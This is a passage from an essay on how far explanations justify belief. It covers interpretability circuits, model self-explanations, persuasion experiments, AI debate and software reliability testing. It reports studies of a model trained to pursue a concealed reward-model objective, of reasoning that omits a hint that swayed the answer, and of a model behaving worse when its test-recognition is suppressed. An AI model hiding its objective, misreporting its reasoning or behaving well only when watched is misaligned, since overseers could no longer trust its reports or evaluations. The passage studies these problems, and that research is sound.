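Méloux and colleagues consider a pragmatic reply, that having several explanations is harmless if each one lets people predict and control the network. Whether this reply works depends on what someone wants to conclude. If a thousand explanations all imply that a network will answer correctly, and one of them is true, we can be confident that it will without knowing which one is true. We should be much less confident of anything on which they disagree. "Exclusive or" has only four combinations of inputs, and all the explanations agree on all four. For a large language model, rival explanations may agree on every tested sentence but disagree about untested ones, which are often why people want an explanation.

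Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the simplest explanation did not leave only one candidate in their networks. They also doubt that one extra neuron is a good enough reason to reject an explanation in favor of a completely different one. They think stricter tests might help, such as requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network that it leaves out. But they accept that the evidence may never settle which explanation is right, just as two formulations of classical mechanics describe the world differently but make the same predictions.

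It is also possible that many apparently rival explanations describe the same mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues studied how five language models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights, copy a word from earlier in a text. They ran repeated automatic searches for circuits on common words, rare words and words in between, treating each group separately, and found 75 circuits. The circuits for common and rare words had different connections, which suggested that the models copied them in different ways. But circuits found with rare words worked about as well on common words, and vice versa. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most of the word groups were enough to achieve at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

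Their explanation is that the search removes connections one at a time. If either of two connections would be enough, it keeps one and drops the other, and a small difference in the words can decide which. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small networks to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. They had already confirmed that the two rules used different components in six of these networks, and the tests detected the difference.

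Other results are less reassuring. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied choices that analysts could reasonably make and obtained different circuits that were not interchangeable. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that circuits with few connections in common can all reproduce the same behaviour. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* found alternative circuits in ordinary language models, more often when the model's confidence in its answer was low. So a researcher who has found one circuit cannot assume that the others are equivalent to it without testing them.

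### Claims that experiments can settle

A researcher can often establish a modest claim about a mechanism even when she can't establish a full explanation. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, calculate how many experiments such a claim needs. Let D be the average amount of information that one experiment gives for distinguishing the real mechanism from the most similar one that would make the claim false, assuming the best choice of experiments. If D is 0, no number of experiments is enough. Otherwise, a method that is sure to establish a true claim in the end, and establishes a false one with probability at most α, needs on average at least

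ln(1/α) / D

experiments. For an error probability of 5%, ln(1/α) is about 3, so if each experiment gives 0.01 units of information, the researcher needs at least 300.

Their example of D = 0 is a pair of small networks that always give the same outputs, although only one contains feedback loops. Watching inputs and outputs can never tell the two apart, but recording a single internal unit can do so with odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials. They also trained 30 networks on one task until all were 100% accurate. The smallest set of units that carried the answer had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

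He and colleagues tested 223 claims about circuits in seven language models with up to 7.6 billion weights, and established 220 of them. A typical claim is that some set of at most two attention heads carries the answer. Several different sets can make this claim true, so someone can be certain of it and still not know which explanation is right.

### What makes one explanation better than another

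Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish two properties that researchers call faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it predicts the network's outputs. It is explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's activations, layer by layer. The Clock formula could be behaviourally faithful to a network that averages points, because both methods give 2 for 8 + 6, but it would not be explanatorily faithful. They think a mechanistic explanation must be about the network itself, refer to things that really exist in it, give an unbroken chain of causes, and make predictions that could turn out false.

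Many incompatible explanations could meet these conditions, so in a companion paper Ayonrinde and Jaburi collect criteria for choosing between them from several traditions in the philosophy of science. They give most weight to whether an explanation is simple, fruitful and hard to vary. A simple explanation has few parts or a short description. A fruitful one predicts data that its author had not seen. An explanation is hard to vary if small changes would either worsen its fit to the data or complicate it without improving the fit enough to justify the added complexity. They rate circuits well for accuracy and testable predictions but poorly for unification, because researchers usually explain one task at a time and rarely say how circuits for different tasks are related.

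They regard these criteria as signs of truth, which raises the question on which Lange disagrees with Roche and Sober. Some of the criteria are ordinary evidence under another name. Fruitfulness, for example, is accuracy on new data. Co-explanation measures how much more probable an explanation makes several facts together than they would be if they were independent. Suppose an explanation gives each of two facts a probability of 0.5, and the pair a probability of 0.5 too. The pair is then twice as probable as it would be if the facts were independent, when its probability would be 0.25. But the pair's probability of 0.5 is already part of the explanation's accuracy, so a researcher who has counted accuracy should not count co-explanation as further evidence.

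Simplicity is different because it does not depend on the data. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that the field has no agreed way to measure it, and different measures can rank the same explanations differently. Researchers could test whether simpler explanations are more often true by comparing explanations of networks whose mechanisms are already known. Bayat Makou and colleagues used such networks to check their own tests.

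### A model's explanations of itself

A language model can also explain itself. In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, compared one such explanation with what it found inside the model. Claude 3.5 Haiku had correctly answered 36 + 59, and Anthropic's researchers traced two paths through the network. One estimated the sum, and the other computed its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done this, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

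The schoolbook method is a sound derivation of 95, so a listener who follows it has good reason to believe the answer, even if she knows that the model's account of itself is false. But it gives her no good reason to believe that the model carried a 1, and she could be mistaken if she used it to predict which sums the model will get wrong. The model had probably learned to describe addition from what people write about it, and learned to do addition separately. Anthropic's own explanation needs testing too, and the company said its method gave satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts it tried.

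Even when a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, as many newer models do, the reasoning can leave out something that affected the answer. In another study from 2025, Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where a model switched to the answer the hint suggested. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in about 39%. The researchers knew the hint had made a difference because they had also run the models without it, so their evidence came from an intervention and not from reading the reasoning.

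But later that year METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found that models nearly always showed they were using a hint when it was too complicated to use without writing out the steps. Written reasoning therefore seems to be better evidence when the model needs it to reach the answer. These figures come from models current in 2025 and may not hold for later ones.

### An audit for a hidden objective

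In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether researchers could discover an objective that a model had been trained to conceal. They trained a language model to give answers that, according to its training documents, would score highly with reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. The documents described invented preferences, such as one for chocolate in recipes, and the trained model added chocolate where it did not belong. Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model.

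Three teams could inspect the model's weights and activations, search its training data and talk to it. Between them they used all of these sources, and all three inferred the objective. The fourth team could only talk to the model and did not find the objective.

The three successful teams observed odd habits in the model, internal activity related to reward models, and documents about what reward models supposedly prefer. They inferred a single objective that would account for all of these, without observing the objective itself. This was an inference to the best explanation, and it was correct. Because the teams had the training data as well as the model's internals, their success does not show that the internals would have been enough. The organisers could also tell the teams whether they were right, which nobody can do when a company audits a model whose objective is unknown.

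Developers have begun to use similar methods in system cards, the reports they publish about a model's abilities and risks. In its 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported that the model often seemed to recognise when it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal activity they associated with this recognition, the model behaved badly more often in some tests. These new runs are evidence that some of its good behaviour depended on recognising a test. But suppressing that activity may also have disturbed other parts of the model, and the change in behaviour alone is not enough to tell which effect caused it.

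## How explanations change people's confidence and accuracy

Someone who reads an explanation in a system card usually cannot repeat the experiments behind it or check every step. She can only notice whether it convinces her. Being convinced should raise her confidence less if an explanation of a false claim would easily have convinced her too.

Suppose an explainer can convince a listener of a true claim with probability a, and of a false one with probability b. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a credence of 0.50 means odds of 1. If he convinces her, then by Bayes' theorem she should multiply her odds by a/b. With a = 0.9 and b = 0.6, that factor is 1.5, and a credence of 0.50 should rise to 0.60. If b were 0.1 instead, it should rise to 0.90. If he tries and fails, she should multiply her odds by (1 − a)/(1 − b). With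 a = 0.9 and b = 0.6, that factor is 0.25, so a credence of 0.50 should fall to 0.20, which is a larger change than if he had convinced her.

When a listener can check an explanation herself, as with a line of algebra, b is close to 0. When she cannot fully check it, she has to estimate b. Her feeling of understanding does not help, because she has the same feeling when a false explanation convinces her. She would need to know how often similar explanations had convinced her and turned out to be wrong. Psychologists can measure this by assigning people to explain true or false claims and counting how often listeners believe them.

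### Learning by thinking

People learn by explaining things. *Cognitive Mapping of Learning by Thinking Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises a 1989 study in which Chi and colleagues watched students work through solved examples. Students who more often explained the examples to themselves did better on later problems. Later researchers prompted some students to explain and compared them with others, which addresses the possibility that good students might simply explain more. *Learning by thinking in natural and artificial minds* (Lombrozo, 2024) reports that explaining improved learning, most of all on problems that went beyond the material. Psychologists call this the self-explanation effect. If both groups have studied the same material, the explainers' advantage cannot come from extra facts about it.

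Lombrozo counts this as learning by thinking, which she contrasts with learning from observation (in which she includes testimony). One of her examples is a driver who knows that it is Wednesday and that she should avoid a certain car park on Wednesdays, but has not connected the two facts. Thinking can also put information into a more useful form. It is easier to see whether a number is even in Arabic numerals than in Roman ones, and the factorisation of n² + n helps in the same way.

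Thinking can also correct mistakes. In one study that Lombrozo describes, thought experiments about moving objects led many participants to contradict themselves, because some cases brought out correct intuitions and others a common misconception. Afterwards they were less likely to rely on the misconception, although nobody had shown them any moving objects.

The conclusions people reach by explaining something may be false. Lombrozo reports evidence that people who explain things prefer explanations with fewer unexplained causes. This preference works like an extra premise, which the explainer may not know she is using. It helps her if the subject does have few such causes, but otherwise she may become confident of something her evidence does not support.

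People are only moderately good at catching their own errors. In another study in Lombrozo's review, participants judged arguments without knowing that they had written some of them earlier. They rejected about two-thirds of their own invalid arguments, so b, the probability of accepting an invalid argument, was about one-third. Even if they had accepted every valid argument, their acceptance would only have tripled the odds that an argument was valid.

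### Teaching grandmasters AlphaZero's ideas

Chess is useful for testing whether experts can learn without new facts, because the rules and the position determine what can follow from every move. A grandmaster who sees a strong line of play learns something he could in principle have worked out from them.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to teach chess grandmasters ideas from AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that became stronger than any human by playing against itself. AlphaZero examines many possible sequences of moves before it moves. The researchers looked for simple patterns, which they call concepts, that distinguished the network's internal activity along the sequence it chose from its activity along worse ones. They kept the concepts that an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero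 could learn from examples and that matched AlphaZero's games better than human games.

Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, then each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts. Next they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's best lines, but without names or descriptions of the concepts. Finally they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

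| Grandmaster | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moves it to another square, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn, and then moves it to the natural one. The seemingly pointless detour works because the advanced pawn exposes Black's king, so White can later give up the queen and come out ahead. Without that pawn move, the same sacrifice loses. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the teaching and two of four new ones after it.

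Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, but if each concept counts as one measurement, the variation between concepts gives a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain is still more than twice that, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

It is less clear what the grandmasters learned. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the grandmasters may have learned only to look for stranger moves, but think that players this experienced already do so. The study had no group of grandmasters who saw AlphaZero's lines from unrelated positions. The researchers did make this comparison with the weaker version of AlphaZero, which learned more from examples of a concept than from random positions. They describe the human results as only a proof of concept.

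The teaching also combined several sources of justification. A grandmaster can check that a sacrifice works, but he may have to trust AlphaZero's verdict that a line leaves White slightly better. He also has to infer the general idea by induction from about four examples, and that inference can be wrong. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, describes a grandmaster who found AlphaZero's move in one of the first puzzles on a concept but rejected AlphaZero's move in a later puzzle on the same concept. He rejected it because of a rook move that Black could play in reply, but AlphaZero's calculations showed that the rook would be badly placed after that move.

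### Confidence without accuracy

People often think they understand something until they have to explain it. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. Their participants rated how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, tried to write out how the devices worked, and then rated their understanding lower. Trying to explain gave them good reason to doubt their understanding, as Socrates' questions did for the boy in the *Meno*. Someone who only listens to an explanation may not discover the gaps in their understanding, because they never have to supply the steps themselves.

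Studies of earlier AI systems found that explanations could increase trust without improving judgement. In 2019 Malin Eiband and colleagues reported that explanations with no real content could produce about as much trust as real ones. In 2021 Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Explanations of this kind make people agree more often without giving them much more reason to.

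Steyvers and colleagues found something similar with language models in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024). They varied the length and wording of the explanations that accompanied a model's answers. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. People were less confident when an explanation included "I am not sure". Such wording would help them if it appeared mainly when the answer was likely to be wrong.

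The listener's own behaviour may also matter. In *Learning Through Dialogue* (2026), signs of confusion and requests for help correlated with larger gains in confidence among users who showed a lot of insight in the conversation, and with smaller gains among users who showed little. These correlations do not establish that asking for help caused either result.

### How often people believe true and false claims

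The four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) let us estimate a and b. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, which were hard enough that students got only about half of them right. Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser and answered them again. The adviser was usually a language model that the researchers had instructed to argue as persuasively as possible for an assigned answer, using false information if necessary.

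In the first experiment, the last conversation was about a question the student had been unsure about, and the model always argued against the student's original answer. Conversations lasted little more than a minute on average. Confidence on the last question rose from 21% to 76%, on a scale where 0% is a pure guess, while accuracy went from 51% to 47%.

The table gives the share of participants who switched to the adviser's answer when it was right and when it was wrong.

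| Adviser and question | Adviser right (a) | Adviser wrong (b) | a/b |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, first question, confident students | 84% | 57% | 1.5 |
| AI, last question, unsure students | 76% | 82% | 0.9 |
| AI, last question, confident adults | 78% | 63% | 1.2 |
| Human, last question, confident adults | 65% | 33% | 2.0 |

For the unsure students, being convinced was no clear evidence that the answer was right, since the difference between 76% and 82% could easily be chance. The confident participants did somewhat better, perhaps because they knew enough about the subject to notice some bad arguments. Human advisers convinced fewer people, but their success depended more on whether they were right, perhaps partly because people argue badly for answers they think are wrong. Advisers who had to argue against their own original answer succeeded 74% of the time when the assigned answer was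 right and 26% when it was wrong. However, the experiment was too small to establish that a/b differs between humans and AI.

To separate the effect of the arguments from that of the adviser's verdict, Jones and colleagues gave some students only a one-line hint that named an answer. When students had been confident and right, a hint naming the wrong answer changed 17% of their answers, while a conversation changed 42%. The arguments therefore more than doubled b. On the earlier questions, among students who never found out the right answers, arguments raised a even more:

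| | Adviser right (a) | Adviser wrong (b) | a/b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hint | 25% | 32% | 0.8 |
| Conversation | 81% | 48% | 1.7 |

This is some of the best evidence in the study that arguments can provide information that a verdict alone does not. But the analysis was exploratory, and because each adviser was always right or always wrong on these questions, students may also have been reacting to earlier conversations. A ratio of 1.7 also raises a credence of 0.50 only to 0.63, much less confidence than most people would have after an argument had changed their mind.

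The experiments also support the claim that people cannot infer b from how convinced they feel. In the second experiment, nobody told the students whether their answers were right. After four conversations, a model that had argued for the wrong answer every time convinced 89% of them on the last question, and one that had always been right convinced 90%. In the third experiment, students who learned the right answer after each conversation followed the reliable model 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%, compared with 38% and 48% without feedback. Even students who had noticed many errors could not tell whether the model was making mistakes or had instructions to mislead them.

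Ordinary assistants are not instructed to defend wrong answers, and people may do better on questions that researchers have not chosen for their difficulty. An assistant's record also matters. If it is right about 95% of questions of some kind, a listener can reasonably be 95% confident in its answer to such a question, even if a equals b. Her confidence then rests on testimony, and the explanation adds nothing to it.

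### New interpretations of old data

An explainer can also change someone's mind by suggesting a new interpretation of facts they already know. Showing people a pattern in their own data can help them, as in the regression problem that Aragones and colleagues studied, but a dishonest explainer can mislead them in the same way. In *Using Models to Persuade*, Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2021) offer a theory of this kind of persuasion, which assumes that people adopt whichever interpretation makes the known facts most probable.

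In their main example, an entrepreneur's first two companies failed and the next three succeeded. An investor initially thinks that every success rate is equally likely and that the same rate applies to all five companies. By the rule Tom used for the urn, the next company has a 4/7 (57%) chance of success. Someone who wants her to invest says that the entrepreneur changed after the second failure, so only the last three companies count. If so, the chance is 4/5 (80%).

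The investor has learned no new fact about the companies, but the new account fits the record better. The probability of two failures followed by three successes is 1.7% if one success rate applied throughout, and 8.3% if the rate changed after the second company. An investor who picks whichever account fits better will accept the new one, even if nothing about the entrepreneur changed.

A more careful investor would take into account that the persuader chose the moment of change after seeing the record. Suppose she had thought beforehand that there was a 10% chance of one change, equally likely to come in any of the four gaps between companies. If there was a change, the probability of the record, averaged over the four gaps, is only 3.8%. Her credence in a change should rise from 10% to about 20%, and her estimate for the next company should be about 61%. If she had not considered a change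 before, the suggestion gives her a reason to be more optimistic, but it justifies an increase of four percentage points instead of 23.

Schwartzstein and Sunderam also find that if an interpretation makes the facts unsurprising, the facts cannot move anyone far from what they already believed. A persuader therefore cannot use one successful free throw to convince people that a player will be the next LeBron James, because ordinary players make free throws all the time and players as good as James are extremely rare. People are easier to mislead when the facts are hard to explain on their current view, or when the data are very random, as in financial markets. A longer record may not protect them, because it gives a persuader more places to claim that something changed.

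The theory assumes that listeners cannot think of new interpretations themselves and do not take into account that the persuader can choose one after seeing the data. *Narrative Persuasion* (Barron and Fries, 2024) tested the theory with participants playing investors and financial advisers. Both saw ten years of a company's successes and failures and knew that its chief executive had changed once, but the investor did not know when. The adviser proposed a year for the change and a success rate for each executive. Some advisers earned more if the investor became optimistic about the current executive, some if the investor became pessimistic, and some if the investor's assessment was accurate.

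In Barron and Fries's experiment, advisers shifted investors' beliefs in the direction that paid the advisers, even when investors knew that the advisers had no extra information. Accounts that fitted the record better were more persuasive, which Barron and Fries confirmed by varying the fit themselves. When investors had to choose between an adviser's account and the true one, they chose the adviser's 49% of the time. Ten results are compatible with many accounts, and a false one can fit them better than the true one, so the investors were not entirely to blame. The average investor got no closer to the truth when the researchers told investors what the adviser stood to gain, nudged them, or gave them private information.

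### Hearing both sides

An opponent might be able to expose false claims that a single explainer can make convincing. Khan and colleagues tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Two language models argued over several rounds for different answers to a question about a long text. The judge could not read the text, but the debaters could quote it, and a program checked whether quotations were genuine. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. Weaker language models did so 76% of the time, compared with 48%. If the two answers were equally likely beforehand, 88% accuracy means the odds that a human judge's choice is right are about 7 to 1.

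Some of this gain came from new observations, since each verified quotation showed the judge part of a text that she could not otherwise see. Suppose the question is whether a ship's captain knew about a leak. If a debater quotes the line in which an engineer tells him, the judge hardly needs an argument. The debaters still help by finding the relevant lines, and an opponent can supply context that keeps a quotation from misleading the judge. The overall scores do not show how much of the gain came from the quotations and how much from the arguments. To separate them, researchers could give some judges the same quotations without the arguments.

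Another 2024 study, by Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind, comes closer to isolating the effect of the arguments. The researchers used weaker language models to judge debates between stronger ones, both on texts that the judges could not see and on problems where the judges had the same information as the debaters. On the hidden texts, judges did better after a debate than when they answered directly. On the other problems, the results were mixed. Debate beat a single adviser on every kind of task when the researchers chose at random whether the adviser defended the right or the wrong answer. So an opponent can protect a judge from a misleading explanation even when neither side has new facts, but a judge who already has all the information may do just as well without the arguments.

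In 2025, Salman Rahman and colleagues reported a similar advantage for human judges, who assessed factual claims about COVID-19 more accurately after hearing two AI advisers argue opposite sides than after hearing only one. Competition does not always have this effect. In Schwartzstein and Sunderam's theory, rival persuaders offer interpretations that fit the known facts ever more closely, and the audience ends up learning little from those facts. However, Barron and Fries found that advisers made less exaggerated claims about the company's future when they had to compete with an account that fitted the record well.

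## What testing cannot show and what explanation cannot show

A listener who doesn't know whether to trust an explainer can sometimes test the system herself instead. She can run a program on a few thousand random inputs and estimate how often it fails without understanding how it works. Testing works much less well when she needs to know that the program almost never fails.

### How much a clean record shows

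Suppose a program fails on a fraction p of its inputs, and someone runs it on n inputs drawn at random. The probability that every run succeeds is (1 − p)ⁿ. If we set this to 0.05 and solve for p, the answer is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 100 runs without a failure, she can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3%. After a million, she can be 95% confident that it is below about 3 in a million. (This "95%" is not a credence. It means that if the failure rate were higher, a clean record would have had a probability below 5%.)

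The rule holds only if the test inputs are a random sample of the inputs the program will meet. The prime program's forty successes came from the first forty inputs, which were not a random sample. The heuristic calculation that predicted 48 primes for n from 40 to 99 also predicts that only about a quarter of the values are prime when n is near a million. Forty random inputs of that size would therefore almost certainly have included a failure. The condition also fails for a language model that behaves better when it recognises a test.

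Even ideal testing takes too long for some purposes. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider an aircraft system that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this standard runs for about 10 billion hours on average before it fails, so a tester would expect to wait 1.1 million years for one copy to fail, or 114 years for the first failure among 10,000 copies tested at once. By the rule of three, the tester would need to see about three times as much operation without a failure to be 95% confident that the system meets the standard.

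Butler and Finelli also considered two shortcuts. The first is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one program they analysed, each fix cut the failure rate to about a quarter of its previous value. If that trend continued, the program would meet the standard after 23 fixes, but the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years to appear. The second shortcut is to have separate teams write the same program and decide the result by a vote on the versions' outputs. If two versions fail independently, each on one input in a thousand, both will fail on only one input in a million.

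Some inputs are hard for every programmer. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and two versions of a program each fail on a random tenth of those and on no others. Each version fails on one input in 1,000, but both fail on one in 10,000, a hundred times as often as independence predicts. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence predicts. Butler and Finelli add that experiments can refute independence for unreliable programs but cannot confirm it for extremely reliable ones, because observing their joint failures would take more than a lifetime. They conclude that people choosing between methods for such programs must rely on extrapolation or "nonexperimental reasoning".

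Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar conclusion with Bayesian methods. Someone who starts with no idea of a program's failure rate, and then sees it run for t hours without failing, should give even odds that it will run for another t hours without failing. She would therefore have to see a billion hours without failure to give even odds on a billion more. She can start with a stronger belief, but then most of her final confidence comes from that belief. If she tests for only a thousand hours and wants even odds on a million, she essentially has to start out believing that the program will run for a million hours.

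Computers have become much faster since then, so engineers can simulate far more tests. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) welcome this in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, which looks back at their earlier paper. But they point out that after a billion simulated tests, the main doubt becomes whether the simulation is accurate and whether the program that checks the results can be trusted.

### How a reason changes what the same tests support

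Suppose someone starts by thinking every failure rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely, and then sees 100 successes. The probability that the next m runs all succeed is 101/(101 + m), which is 99% for a single run and about 1 in 10,000 for a million runs.

Now suppose that she has also heard an explanation that gives her a credence of 0.5 that the program never fails. If it can fail, she still thinks every failure rate equally likely. A program that never fails is certain to pass 100 tests, and one that can fail has an average chance of 1/101 of passing them. By Bayes' theorem, her credence that it never fails should rise to

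0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5/101),

or about 0.99. Her credence that the next million runs will all succeed is then also about 0.99, instead of 1 in 10,000. Even a weak reason makes a great difference. If the explanation had given her a credence of only 0.01, the same tests would have raised it to about 0.5.

The explanation helps this much because it leads her to give some credence to a failure rate of exactly 0. When she thought every failure rate equally likely, she gave that rate no credence, and no number of successes could have changed that.

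These figures depend on what she thinks a faulty program would do. If she spreads her credence evenly over all failure rates, she expects that a faulty program would probably fail soon. If she starts at 0.5 but thinks a faulty program would fail on one input in 100, the tests raise her credence only to 0.73. If she thinks it would fail on one input in 10,000, they leave it at 0.50.

Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, work out the worst case, the failure rate that would make the tests least reassuring. Even then, someone with a starting credence of 50% who has seen 100 successes can be at least 83% confident of the next 100. This figure falls as she looks further ahead. For the next million runs it is hardly above 50%, so the 100 tests add almost nothing to the confidence the explanation gave her about a run that long.

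To justify 0.99, she also needs a reason to think a fault would have shown up. Someone who has read the remainder program has one, because the program applies the same formula to every input. If the programmer had typed n² + 2n by mistake, the program would print 1 for every odd number. But a program with a special instruction for a single rare input could pass any practical number of random tests.

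### Possibly perfect programs

*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) calls a program perfect if it will never fail in a way that matters for safety, however long people use it. A program is "possibly perfect" if it is simple enough for perfection to be a serious possibility, and engineers can then assign a probability to its being perfect.

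The idea came from the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, which has two systems for shutting down the reactor in an emergency. The main one has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody wanted to claim it was free of faults. Its builders had to show only that it would fail in at most one emergency in a thousand. The backup is much simpler and does not use software. Suppose engineers give it a 1% chance of being imperfect. Even if an imperfect backup failed whenever the main system did, the probability of both failing in an emergency would be at most 0.001 × 0.01, or 1 in 100,000.

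Multiplying is safer here than it was for the two versions of a program. A hard emergency makes both systems more likely to fail, but it cannot affect whether the backup already has a design fault. Littlewood and Rushby still add another 1 in 100,000 for mistakes that could affect both systems, such as misunderstanding what the reactor needs, for a total of 2 in 100,000.

A credence that a program is perfect also has a practical advantage over a failure rate, because a program that never fails on any possible input works for every user. A failure rate depends on the user's inputs, so a program that fails on one input in a thousand for one user might fail on one in ten for another.

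The 1% is hard to justify. One possible justification is a good record with similar programs. If ten programs built in the same way have all been perfect, and someone began with no idea how often the method works, her credence that the next will be perfect should be 11/12, or about 0.92. But nobody knows that the ten were perfect, only that they have not failed yet. Engineers also have no agreed way of measuring how similar two programs are, as Littlewood and Strigini point out. Another possible justification is expert judgement, but an expert on reactor software may never find out whether she was right, and Strigini and Povyakalo note that experts judge probabilities well mainly when they find out soon, as weather forecasters do.

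A proof, or an explanation that someone can check, seems a better source of confidence than testing. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that for simple and thoroughly checked software, a probability of imperfection between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 is credible, though they admit that nobody has experience making such estimates. Engineers could make better estimates if they knew how often "proved" properties had turned out to be false, but Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody collected this information. A listener likewise needs to know how often explanations that convinced her have turned out to be false.

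The starting credence also must not come from the tests. Someone might look at forty primes, propose that the formula always yields primes, and give this a credence of 0.5 because it fits them so well. If they then update on the same forty primes, they have counted them twice.

### Proofs and machines

In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer argued that no proof about a program can guarantee what a physical computer will do when it runs that program. A proof can settle what the program's instructions produce on an abstract machine, because that machine follows certain rules by definition. Whether a physical machine follows the same rules depends on its circuits, and people can find this out only by observation.

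Many computer scientists were angry, and ten of them wrote a joint letter saying that Fetzer had misrepresented what program verification is for. Tony Hoare, whose 1969 work was one of Fetzer's targets, had already written that even a fully verified system would be only as trustworthy as its electronics. The logician Jon Barwise saw the problem as a case of the gap between a mathematical model and the thing it models, which exists wherever people apply mathematics. An engineer who calculates the load on a bridge has proved something about an idealised bridge, but nobody thinks the calculation is worthless.

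The gap can still cause errors. Many computers store whole numbers in 32 bits, with a maximum of 2,147,483,647. At n = 46,341, n² + n exceeds this, and the usual result is a negative number. A proof that n² + n is never negative would be valid, but the machine would print −2,147,432,674. The remainder program still gives the right answer, because the machine has in effect subtracted an even number. In 2006 the programmer Joshua Bloch reported such an error in a search method that Jon Bentley had proved correct in a well-known textbook. On lists of about a billion items, the method added two positions and got a negative number. Bloch's own version, with the same error, had been in Java's standard library for years.

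Fetzer seems right about what a proof covers, but a proof can still help predict what the machine will do. Before the proof, someone could doubt both the program's logic and the machine. Afterwards she has only the machine to doubt, and she can draw on an enormous number of runs by other people who use the same kind of processor. Her confidence in the machine is still inductive and can be mistaken. In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely found, while doing calculations about twin primes, that Intel's Pentium processor got certain divisions wrong. Intel estimated that this affected one random division in nine billion. By the rule of three, a tester would have needed about 27 billion random divisions without an error to be 95% confident that the rate was lower than that.

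### Galileo's falling stones

A proof about a program starts from a complete description of the program. Nobody has such a description of nature, yet some arguments seem to show how nature behaves without any new observation. The best-known example is in Galileo's *Two New Sciences* (1638). Aristotle's followers held that heavier bodies fall faster. On their view, a large stone might fall at a speed of 8 and a small one at 4. If the two are tied together, the small stone should slow the large one, so the pair should fall slower than 8. But the pair is heavier than the large stone alone, so it should also fall faster than 8. Galileo concluded that the two stones must fall at the same speed.

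The philosopher James Robert Brown thinks Galileo's readers learned a law of nature a priori. He holds that in a few thought experiments like this one, people grasp a law directly, much as some philosophers think we grasp mathematical facts. The readers had no new data, and the conclusion is not a truth of logic, since bodies could have fallen differently. Brown also denies that the readers merely made the smallest change that would repair the old theory.

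John Norton, a philosopher of physics, replies that a thought experiment is an argument in picturesque form. If it reaches a conclusion about nature, some premise must contain information about nature, which people get from experience. Galileo's argument needs the premise that the speed of a falling body depends only on its weight. Without that premise, the contradiction shows only that heavier bodies don't always fall faster.

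We can check this by imagining a world in which the premise that weight determines speed is false. Suppose that gold falls at a speed of 8 and wood at a speed of 4, whatever the size of the piece. If someone ties a gold ball to a wooden one of equal mass, the pair falls at a speed of 6. The pair is heavier than the gold ball but slower, which is not a contradiction in that world. Thinking about tied stones cannot show that our world is different, so physicists have had to compare how different materials fall. Final results from the French satellite MICROSCOPE, published in 2022, showed that titanium and platinum fall alike to about one part in a thousand trillion.

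Brown can answer that Norton's argument is a later reconstruction, and that Galileo's readers saw the result without going through its premises. That may be how they came to believe it. But Aristotle's followers had also thought it obvious how stones fall, so a reader needs a way to tell a real insight from a mistaken one. Looking for the premises is the best way anyone has suggested. The algebra behind the remainder program has no hidden premise of this kind, because nobody can describe a consistent world in which the product of two neighbouring whole numbers is odd.

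### Facts about a model's inputs

Explanations of neural networks combine both kinds of claim. The weights determine what a language model does with a given message, but not which messages people will send. Mike Winer, who wrote the Alignment Research Center post on the meaning of "mechanistic", says that no analysis of a model can reveal how often people ask for homework help rather than relationship advice, so someone has to measure it.

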